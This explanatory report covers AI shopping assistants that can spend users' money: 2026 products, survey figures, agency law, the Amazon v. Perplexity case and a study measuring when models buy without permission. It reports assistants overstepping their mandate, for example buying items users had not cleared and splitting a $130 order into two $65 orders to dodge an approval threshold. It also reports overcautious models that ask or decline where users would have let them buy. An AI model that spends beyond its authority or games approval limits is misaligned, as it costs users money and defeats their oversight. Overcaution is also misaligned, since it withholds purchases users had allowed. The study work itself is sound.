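# AI assistants that commit their users' money: authority, lock-in and the legitimacy of contracts a machine accepts

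## An assistant that can spend its user's money

A personal AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out tasks for one person across websites and apps. In shopping, it used to only compare products and advise the user, who then paid on the shop's site. During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others released assistants or shopping tools that can also complete the purchase. The company that supplies the assistant is its provider. The mandate is the authorisation the user gives the assistant, and it covers the task, the limits, the duration and how the user can revoke it.

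In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer and competition law, described agentic AI as a move from using tools to delegating outcomes. A tool informs a decision but leaves the user to coordinate, monitor and act. The newer systems decide and act themselves, and some can make payments. In March 2026 the authority found that most of the AI that consumers encountered was still a tool, and that early shopping assistants took only simple steps, which the user confirmed.

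### From recommendation to purchase

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) arranges the steps from advising to buying as a ladder with five rungs: recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout and purchase. If a user needs detergent, for example, an assistant at the recommend rung tells them which brand is the best value, and at the shortlist rung it offers two or three candidates to choose from. At the cart rung it places a bottle in the basket on the shop's site, at checkout it fills in the address and means of payment, and at purchase it submits the order. At any point it can instead look up more information, ask the user a question or stop.

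Shimizu and colleagues count a model as committing once it reaches the cart, because there it begins to act inside the transaction. The choice of threshold hardly mattered in their tests, because a model that reached the cart went on to checkout or purchase 97% of the time. It matters more for the user's money and legal position. A full cart costs nothing, and the user can empty it. In a stricter sense, an assistant makes a commitment when its act leaves the user owing money or bound by terms. That normally happens only when it places the order, although a shop that requires an account may require the assistant to accept its terms of use some steps earlier.

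An assistant with a saved card and a login is always technically able to spend its user's money, but that doesn't mean it has permission to.

### Three purchases

Suppose a user lets an assistant compare prices and buy household goods and services without asking, up to $50 a purchase and $200 a month. The user gives no other instructions. In one month, the assistant makes three purchases.

The assistant buys detergent for $18 from the user's usual shop. It buys headphones for $49 from a seller with no ratings, on final-sale terms, so the user cannot return them simply for changing their mind. It also signs the user up for an internet plan that costs $1 for the first month and then a price set by the plan's terms.

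The three charges come to $68. Each is under $50, and the total is under $200.

### The parties and what each can see

Each of these purchases involves five parties: the user, the provider, the merchant, the service that processes the payment, and the card issuer (the bank that gave the user the card and sends the bill). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the merchant's side and the issuer.

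ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, lets the assistant pay with a card that the user adds once. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, when the assistant is ready to pay, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then creates a payment token, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) describes as a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the shop nor the assistant receives the real card details. The assistant does give the shop a delivery address and contact details, as Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports. Banks and networks still check the transaction,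 and the approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. That record does not prove that the shop accepted the order, so the user has to look for the shop's own confirmation.

The parties to a purchase have different information about it. The provider runs the assistant, so it is best placed to know what the user asked for and which alternatives the assistant passed over. The merchant knows its own terms and the order, but often cannot tell that a program placed it. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that only 23% of merchants could distinguish AI-driven traffic from human traffic. The payment service and the issuer have less information, because an ordinary card authorisation identifies the merchant and the amount but does not normally list the goods or the conditions of sale. An issuer would see the three purchases above as charges of $18, $49 and $1, the smallest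 being the internet plan.

If there is an approval screen, the user sees everything on it. Under a spending limit there may be no such screen, and the user then learns of the purchase afterwards, from the assistant or the card statement. The merchant and the card issuer ordinarily cannot see the mandate, a problem that digitally signed mandates are meant to solve.

### What is on offer in late 2026

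OpenAI first tried selling through ChatGPT with its own checkout, called Instant Checkout. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced it on 29 September 2025 for US users, beginning with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. It also promised to add more than a million merchants that use Shopify, whose software runs online shops. The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details inside the chat. ChatGPT passed the order to the merchant, which accepted or declined it, took the payment and shipped the goods. The payment token worked only for a specific amount and merchant.

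Few merchants adopted Instant Checkout. Fortune (2026) put the fee at 4% of the transaction, which merchants thought too expensive. According to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, Shopify's president said on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind. Walmart had joined, but Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) quotes a Walmart executive as saying that conversion, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's own site. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) dates the removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March. On 24 March, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had lacked flexibility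 and that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. TechInformed noted, however, that OpenAI's documentation still offered the feature to approved partners.

Instant Checkout failed as a way to shop inside a chat window. Its users confirmed every step themselves, so its failure doesn't show whether people would let an assistant buy unsupervised.

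OpenAI returned to purchases in November with the wallet, this time paying through the shops' existing checkouts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is available at first only to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, who use it through dots, the personal assistants the company announced in September. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes the wallet as paying within limits that the customer sets. In the first release, though, the assistant gets only as far as the checkout step of the ladder, and the user approves each purchase. OpenAI plans to add spending caps, product categories and time periods later.

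Walmart has announced Agent Profiles, which are closer to the mandate in the example. According to Medianews, they give each assistant a separate profile on the customer's account. By default the customer approves every purchase, but can instead let the assistant spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart reserves the right to ask for approval even below the limit. Amazon has a tool that tracks an item's price and buys the item when the price falls far enough. Reporters at KSL, a Salt Lake City broadcaster, tried it before Christmas 2025. On 4 November, Google began letting shoppers in Canada buy inside its Gemini app and the AI Mode of its search engine, with the shop remaining the seller. Meta's Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to recover the running costs from transaction fees.

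What an assistant can do also depends on the shop. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September and is suing the AI company Perplexity over a browser that Amazon alleges conceals automated shopping. Gap and Coach let assistants look through their catalogues but not buy. The same assistant with the same mandate may therefore complete a purchase at one shop but get only as far as a shortlist at another.

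### How much people use them

Purchases by assistants are still a very small part of retail. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that assistants placed $20 million of orders through Link, the payment company Stripe's digital wallet, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe had processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, about 2,000 times as much. Link is only one wallet, but the fraud-prevention company Accertify also found that assistants made well under 1% of purchases, although they placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports Accertify's figures alongside one from a competitor, Forter. Forter's network handled 115 times as many assistant orders as a year before, mostly because there were so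 few in 2025.

Advising shoppers is a far bigger business for AI assistants than buying for them. In June, eMarketer forecast in *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* that US online sales through AI platforms would pass $20 billion in 2026. It forecasts $1.44 billion for sales that an assistant completes from end to end, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

Part of the reason may be that the assistants are not yet very good at shopping. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and Wahba reports that 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. NDTV Profit reports that in more than half of the failures, the assistant bought something that did not match the stated requirements. Together, these figures imply that more than one attempt in five ended in a wrong purchase. Visa sells payment controls for such assistants,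 so it has some interest in this finding, but it has a larger interest in people using the assistants.

Surveys also find that more people use AI for shopping advice than trust it to pay. The National Retail Federation reported that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Wahba cites figures showing that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

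The most detailed survey comes from Accenture, a consultancy. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 25,590 consumers surveyed online in 16 countries in January 2026. Of these, 74% would have an assistant carry out specific tasks strictly on their instructions, such as negotiating a deal, resolving a complaint, renewing a subscription or reordering. A smaller group, 32%, would let it choose what to buy within a budget and then approve the payment themselves. Only 9% would let it start and finish purchases alone within set boundaries. The survey also found that 74% said they would trust a personal assistant more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. Shimizu and colleagues cite the survey at second hand, reporting that 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks and only about one in ten would allow an assistant to complete a purchase autonomously.

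Most people keep the decision about what to buy, or the final approval, for themselves. Reluctance to let software pay cannot alone explain the fall from 74% to 9%, because renewing a subscription and reordering detergent also cost money. The user in the example has given up both the decision and the approval, and so belongs with the 9%. Accenture illustrates that group with a person who delegates grocery shopping with a limit of $200 a week. Openness to autonomous buying was highest, at 12.5%, for recurring services such as insurance, telecoms and utilities, the category that includes internet plans. One interviewee in Hong Kong was happy to delegate buying detergent because it was "routine and boring".

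Accenture advises retailers and consumer brands on preparing for these assistants, and in its report it urges them to act now. That is a reason for caution about the 74%, but less so about the 9%, which does not help Accenture's case. Both figures describe what people expect to do with products that most of them had never used.

Survey results also depend a good deal on wording. When Okta, a company that sells identity and access software, asked people how likely they were to let an assistant complete a purchase that they hadn't reviewed, 31% said likely and 67% unlikely, according to Digiday. Someone thinking of a repeat order could answer "likely" in Okta's survey and still fall outside Accenture's 9%. Accertify found that 8% of consumers had actually let an assistant buy for them.

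### Three questions about each purchase

The detergent, the headphones and the internet plan each raise the same three questions.

- Did the user authorise it? The answer depends on what the mandate covers, which may be more or less than the sums in it.
- Does it bind the user? This is a question of law: whether the contract that the assistant accepted counts as the user's own, and whether it is valid.
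- Is it legitimate? A purchase can be correct, and the contract behind it valid, and it remains to ask whether the user has good reason to accept it as binding.

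## What the assistant is authorised to do

The user in the example above lets the assistant buy household goods and services for up to $50 without asking. The user then types, "find me a shirt under $30 but do not buy it." The assistant has a valid login at a clothes shop and a saved card. It finds a shirt for $24 in the user's size, and the shop has only two left. The instruction clearly forbids the purchase, but several other facts point towards it, and anyone who looked at only one of them could wrongly conclude that the assistant may buy the shirt.

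### Four things that can come apart

The user would probably like to own the shirt. They asked for one, the price is right, and they might well say yes if the assistant asked. This suggests that they would authorise the purchase, but they have not done so yet. They may want to feel the fabric first, wait until payday or compare the shirt with one they saw in town. An assistant that buys the shirt because it predicts the user would agree takes away their chance to refuse.

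The assistant also has access permission, the technical ability to log in and pay with the card. The user set up that access for other purchases, and it stays the same even when the latest instruction is narrow.

The assistant is authorised only to find a shirt and report back. The $30 figure describes the shirt and doesn't give the assistant permission to spend that amount. The standing $50 limit doesn't authorise the purchase either, because it applies to household goods, which hardly include shirts, and a later, specific instruction would override it anyway.

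Finally, the shop's terms may allow automated buyers, restrict them to the site's public pages or forbid them. The assistant needs permission from both the user and the shop, because neither can consent on the other's behalf.

The answers change with each step the assistant might take:

| Step | User would like it | Assistant can do it | User has authorised it | Shop permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
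| Compare shirts on public pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Log in to see the user's own prices | Probably | Yes | Probably | Depends on its terms |
| Put the shirt in the basket | Perhaps | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on its terms |
| Order the shirt | Perhaps | Yes | No | Depends on its terms |

The middle rows are uncertain because the user didn't mention logging in or filling the basket. Logging in may be the only way to see the price this customer would pay, so it is plausibly part of finding a shirt under $30. Filling the basket adds nothing to the search. Lawyers settle such gaps with a method they developed for people who run errands for others.

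### Authority in agency law

In agency law, the principal gives a task and the agent carries it out. The standard American statement of the rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 2006. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes its definition, under which an agency relationship arises when the principal shows agreement to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent can then change the principal's legal position towards third parties such as shops, and owes the principal duties, including loyalty.

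People disagree about whether a program can be an agent in this sense. The disagreement is easier to follow once you know how the rules would apply if it could.

Actual authority comes from the dealings between the principal and the agent. It is express when the principal states it. A user who tells the assistant "Buy the blue shirt at $24" gives it express authority for that purchase, and can expressly deny that authority by saying "do not buy it".

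No instruction lists everything, so an agent also has implied actual authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require at the time. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent told to send a document overnight, for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75, and the principal named neither. An agent who picks UPS because the mail has been unreliable lately has probably stayed within their authority, even though it costs $20 more. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded it and would have to pay the extra $50. By the same test, an assistant told to buy the $24 shirt has implied authority to pay the sales tax and choose ordinary delivery.

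Implied authority is hard for software to follow because what is reasonable can change from week to week. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant shopping for groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu. Even a sensible reading of the user's wishes, such as "Obtain the items at the best cost", doesn't settle whether to pay the new price for eggs or leave them out. They also cite a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

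Under the reasonable-understanding test, the assistant in the running example is clearly authorised to buy the detergent, which is a household good from the usual shop at an ordinary price. Its authority to buy the headphones is doubtful. They may not be household goods, and a human shopper would hesitate to buy something unreturnable for somebody else from a seller without ratings. A human shopper would also notice that the $1 for the internet plan pays for only the first month. Permission to spend up to $50 a purchase doesn't clearly cover the later charges, so a careful agent would ask the user.

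Apparent authority exists when the shop reasonably believes that the agent may buy, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose the clothes shop offers profiles like the ones Walmart has announced, and the user sets one up to let the assistant spend up to $50. The user then privately tells the assistant not to buy the shirt, but it buys the shirt anyway. The assistant had no actual authority to do so, but the shop relied on the user's profile and had no way to learn of the instruction, so under this rule the user owes the $24.

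Without the profile, the shop has a weaker case. If the assistant just says it has permission, the shop's belief comes from the assistant, which is not enough. If the assistant logs in with the user's password and doesn't identify itself, the shop thinks it is dealing directly with the user and forms no belief about an agent. A shop that wants to rely on the user's permission needs something from the user that it can check, such as a signed mandate.

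A principal can also approve an act after the event, which lawyers call ratification. If the assistant buys the shirt against instructions and the user, knowing this, keeps and wears it, the user has ratified the purchase, which then counts as authorised from the start. But the principal must know the material facts. A user who notices a $1 charge from an internet company and lets it pass has not ratified the later charges if they did not know that the plan would continue at another price. The principal must also ratify the whole transaction, so the user cannot keep the shirt while rejecting the delivery fee.

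### Whether software can be an agent

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be either a principal or an agent. If a program malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument. The comment dates from 2006, when a program that bought things followed rules that somebody had written in advance.

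Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, reach a similar conclusion about today's systems. They note that an agent, as the Restatement defines it, agrees to be under the principal's control, and software does not agree to anything. They add that the law deters misconduct by human agents with the threat of liability or even prosecution, which does not work on a program. But software allows some controls that are impossible with a person. Many programs deal with each other through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. If a shop's API has no request for placing an order, an assistant confined to that API cannot buy anything, whatever its model generates. Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law to identify the harms to avoid and the goals to meet, and leave engineers to work out how.

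They are answering legal scholars who want to bring the assistants closer to human agents. Jonathan Zittrain, they report, has called on society "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense", and worries that an order for pizza might end in a thousand pizzas. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI systems as risky agents that lack intentions. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further, and argue that software with general human-level intelligence, which they expect soon, should be treated as humans are. These proposals are quite different, but they share a case for using agency law now. An assistant gets an incomplete instruction, fills the gaps itself and then knows more than the user about what it did. Courts worked out the rules on authority for those circumstances.

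An advocate of agency law could also answer the point about consent by noting that courts judge whether a human agent agreed from outward conduct, and an assistant that replies "I'll find you a shirt" and starts searching displays the same conduct. But a human agent who consents takes on duties, and the principal can sue if the agent breaks them. Nobody can sue the assistant, so in the courier example there would be no one to pay the extra $50.

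The argument from incomplete instructions is better, since any dispute over a purchase needs some standard for filling the gaps in them. But a court need not declare the program an agent to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the user's instruction. In that respect, Desai and Riedl's approach keeps the most useful part of agency law without the parts that require a person.

Calling the assistant a tool is not always better for the user, though. If it is an agent, a purchase outside its actual and apparent authority does not bind the user unless the user ratifies it. A tool has no authority to exceed, so on a strict version of the tool view the forbidden shirt is the user's own order, much as if their finger had slipped, and they need another ground for escaping it, such as mistake. How far electronic-contract statutes soften this result is a separate matter.

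The provider may be the agent. It is a legal person, so it can agree to act for somebody, owe duties and pay damages. It also runs the model and receives the user's instructions, much like a buying service that works by machine. If the provider is the agent, the user can sue it for the extra $50. The main objection is that the provider may have agreed only to supply software, not to act under the user's control in each purchase. Its terms may say so, but in American law the parties' choice of label does not settle whether one is the other's agent.

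The provider would gain nothing by saying that the program acted by itself. Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada tried a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount. The airline said it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The ruling stops a company from denying responsibility for its own software. But that chatbot worked for the company that ran it, so the ruling leaves open whether a provider acts for the millions of people who use an assistant. The answer probably depends on the product. A provider that sells a program to run on the user's laptop looks like a toolmaker, but it is much harder for a provider to claim to be one if it holds the user's card, chooses the seller and places the order from its own servers.

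### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, an American appeal court considered for the first time whether such an assistant is a tool, in a case brought by a shop. Neither side disputed that users had sent the assistant to the shop, and the question was whether the users' permission was enough.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it works. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The assistant can also log in to the user's account and place an order.

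Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise its AI products to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep Comet out, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

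Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. The accounts belonged to Amazon's customers and the computers to Amazon, so it mattered whose authorisation counted. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

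On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that holds while a case continues. She thought the question close but expected Amazon to win. The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. User consent and platform authorisation were therefore separate requirements. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping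 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had put the order on hold before it took effect.

The appeal court heard argument in June and vacated the injunction on 4 August. It based its decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not rule that a user's consent outweighs a platform's refusal. According to Wilson Sonsini, the court reasoned that only the browser on the user's machine requests pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchange information with the assistant and never contact Amazon directly. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had gained entry indirectly, using the assistant as its instrument, and concluded that the user had gained entry with the assistant's help.

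The assistant itself also could not be the one accessing the computer, because the statute applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

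The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray explain that the earlier court had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The judges found Comet more like the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant was more active than the extension, but its maker's servers did not contact the site either.

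The ruling concerns only the word "access" in one federal statute and its Californian counterpart, and it leaves other claims against Perplexity open. In a footnote, the court adds that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court did not rule generally that an assistant cannot be an agent, since it was interpreting a law about hacking and no purchase was in dispute.

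Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that the company's own servers contradicted. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December, a judge narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's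 *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The August decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon, so it may not protect a version of the assistant that works differently.

### Whether users may send an assistant into their own accounts

The wider argument is about whether users should be allowed to send an assistant into an account when the site objects. One proposal is to presume that the assistant is authorised to go wherever its user may go, unless the site has a good reason to exclude it.

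The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in support of Perplexity that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant, that they already have the right to enter their accounts, and that it does nothing there they couldn't do by hand. In comments appended to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that people could accidentally get into serious legal trouble if they had to check for permission at every site they visited.

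According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. In Constantin's account, Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalisation of its shopping pages and show people products that don't reflect their history. The two companies seem to be describing much the same effect. A shopper who wants the cheapest shirt may use an assistant in order to skip the shop's suggestions.

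Amazon's case for control starts with its customers' agreement to its conditions of use. When it blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September, the pop-up shown to users cited that agreement. Amazon also cites security, telling reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared the relationship to that between online travel agencies and airlines, or between food delivery apps and restaurants, and said the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Goldman also sees some merit in Amazon's side, because server operators must be able to exclude others to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of this power than they need.

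The delivery comparison works only if the assistant is a business standing between the shop and the customer. If it is the customer's tool, it is more like the phone they use to call a restaurant, which the restaurant has no right to choose. The Ninth Circuit's test gives a technical answer to this version of the tool-or-agent dispute. A browser on the user's laptop counts as the phone, while a service that contacts the shop from the provider's own servers may count as the delivery company. That is not a very satisfying guide to what the law should permit, because two users could give the same instruction and get the same shirt, and whether each purchase was lawful would depend on where the software ran.

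Requiring an assistant to identify itself is a more promising basis for compromise. A shop has good reasons to want to know that a program is placing an order, for instance to detect fraud. A rule could require disclosure, but it would also have to limit the shop's right to refuse such orders, because otherwise disclosure would make assistants easier to block.

A presumption of this kind should cover only access to the account. A valid login does not show that the user authorised everything the assistant does with it. In the shirt example, the assistant has a valid login but no permission to buy.

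Perplexity won the August ruling because the user is the one who accesses Amazon, so the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, and the ruling's footnote on terms of service gives them no reassurance. Suing customers over a shirt would be bad for business, so Amazon is more likely to close an account or cancel an order. Under the terms as Cooley describes them, an assistant that identifies itself may look for the shirt on Amazon's public pages but may not log in to buy it, even if the user has told it to.

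## Spending limits and when the assistant should ask

Even when a shop lets an assistant log in and order, the user has to decide which purchases the assistant can make without asking. Walmart's planned profiles set that limit mainly as a sum of money, and so will the spending caps OpenAI has promised for its wallet. A sum is easy to state and easy for software to check, but it leaves out most of what a careful person would consider before buying the $49 headphones.

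### What a spending limit covers

A spending limit is a sum below which the assistant may buy without asking. The user also has to say what counts towards it, and there are four common bases:

- A limit per purchase caps each order, for example at $50.
- A limit per period caps the total over a week or a month.
- A limit per category caps one kind of goods, such as $80 a month for groceries. A limit of zero forbids the category.
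- A limit per merchant caps spending at one shop. Setting it to zero for every shop that isn't on a list confines the assistant to that list.

A mandate can combine several limits, and the assistant may then buy without asking only if the purchase meets all of them. The user in the running example set limits of $50 per purchase and $200 per month. If a purchase costs p dollars and the assistant has already spent s dollars that month, it may go ahead when p ≤ 50 and s + p ≤ 200. After the detergent and the headphones, s is 67, so the $1 internet plan is well within both limits.

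The price p should be everything the user will pay. In *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending human money*, a funding proposal for a test called PayBench, Plunkett counts tax, shipping, fees, currency conversion and recurring charges towards the limit. An assistant told to find a charger under $50 therefore breaks the limit if shipping brings the total to $53.98. Plunkett also describes an assistant that splits a $130 purchase into two orders of $65 because anything above $100 needs approval, so a limit per purchase needs a rule for when two orders count as one.

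The running total s depends on when the period starts. If the $200 limit resets on the first of each month, the assistant could spend $200 on 31 March and another $200 the next day. Calculating s over the previous thirty days would prevent this.

Limits by category raise a different problem, because someone or something has to decide which category a purchase belongs to, as with the headphones under a mandate for household goods. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort an assistant's tools by what they do, such as spending, sending or deleting, and then simulated a rule that blocked each category in turn. The rule missed 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. When Yan repeated the test on ten deliberately difficult tools, the model gave five of them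 different action labels from one run to the next. The study tested tools rather than products, but a model that sorts purchases has to make similar judgements.

A spending limit caps how much the user can lose, apart from any charges that continue after the purchase. A user who sets the limit at $200 a month because they can afford to lose that much could reasonably decide to check only the price and accept an occasional bad purchase. But the user may instead have chosen $50 as the most a sensible household purchase should cost, and then the limit protects them much less. Lowering it to $20 would block the headphones, but it would also block a $30 pack of detergent from the usual shop and still allow a $15 gadget on final sale from an unknown seller.

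### What a price ceiling leaves out

Shimizu and colleagues tested how much these other facts matter to people and to models. They built each scenario around a shopper with a recurring concern, such as shoes that run narrow. They found fifteen such shoppers in Amazon clothing reviews and wrote five hotel-booking scenarios from concerns in Booking.com reviews.

Every scenario starts with a version in which everything favours buying. The item suits the shopper's taste, the product information resolves the concern, the shopper can return the item, it is in stock, and the price is well under a stated ceiling for buying automatically. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and kept the product and the request the same:

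- *Evidence.* The reviews disagree about the shopper's concern, or there is no information about it at all. Shimizu and colleagues call this factor warrant.
- *Reversibility.* The item is on final sale, or the hotel room is non-refundable.
- *Price.* The price is 12%, 35% or 90% of the ceiling, where the favourable version has it at 60%.
- *Urgency.* Stock is low and likely to sell out.
- *Fit.* The item is a poor match for the shopper's taste.

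One variant deliberately changes both the price and the seller. The item costs 12% of the ceiling for no stated reason, and the seller is new and has no ratings. Its counterpart offers the same discount, but in the regular seller's end-of-season clearance. Comparing the two separates the effect of suspicious circumstances from that of a low price. Some other variants also combine factors, such as a final sale with no evidence.

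Sixteen models from four vendors each received the facts on a short card and chose a step between recommendation and purchase. Fifteen people judged 270 of the same cases (fifteen scenarios in eighteen variants). As the shopper, they chose the furthest action they would allow without a further question: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

The ceiling worked very well. When the researchers priced an otherwise favourable item 20% above it, the models went ahead in only 0.4% of cases, and even those that bought most freely below the ceiling stopped above it. Below the ceiling, price made little difference under neutral or permissive instructions. The models went ahead in 91% to 99% of those cases, whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the ceiling. Under cautious instructions, they went ahead less often as the price rose.

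The headphones cost 98% of the user's limit, so the price probably wouldn't stop these models from buying them. Their reactions to the seller would vary much more. In a follow-up where the seller had no ratings but the price was ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead with the purchase, two Gemini 2.5 models did so in 23% and 27% of cases, and the models that bought most freely did so in 93% to 100%.

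The wording of the instruction affected how models treated final sales. They held back from buying final-sale clothing in 92% of cases when the user told the assistant to ask if there was any doubt, but in 17% when the user told it to "just buy the best match". The people agreed more about final sales than about any other factor, and nearly all of them wanted the assistant to confirm first. A user who says "without asking" to save time on detergent may therefore remove the caution they would want for the headphones.

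When an item with poor evidence was about to sell out, people became more cautious, but models given the most permissive instruction became more likely to buy it, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 40 for one model.

Each model also labelled the quality of the evidence when it made its choice. In 60% of the cases where a model bought an item on weak evidence, it had labelled that evidence as missing or conflicting, so better reading of product pages would not prevent those purchases.

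### Measuring overreach

An assistant overreaches when it goes further towards a purchase than the user would have let it go without asking. Measuring overreach requires knowing what the user would have allowed, so the fifteen people matter as much as the sixteen models.

Shimizu and colleagues rank the three answers (don't buy, confirm first, buy automatically) and count how many steps the model's answer went past the person's. If the model bought the item when the person chose "confirm first", it overreached by one step. If the person chose "don't buy", it overreached by two. They score overcaution the same way, so a model that asks when the person would have let it buy is one step too cautious. Changing the instruction mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. Under the cautious instructions, every model overreached relatively little, but the models often asked or declined where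 people would have let them buy. Under permissive instructions, the models differed more. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overreached least and were the most overcautious, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and two others overreached by more than 0.85 of a step on average and were seldom too cautious.

A simpler measure is how often the model bought something when the person had not cleared an automatic purchase. This rate ranged from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers then summarized each person's answers as a short policy, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the model's instructions. The rate fell for all sixteen models, to between 11% and 48%. The models asked in 32% of cases, up from 4%, but they also missed 36% of the purchases the person would have allowed, up from 15%.

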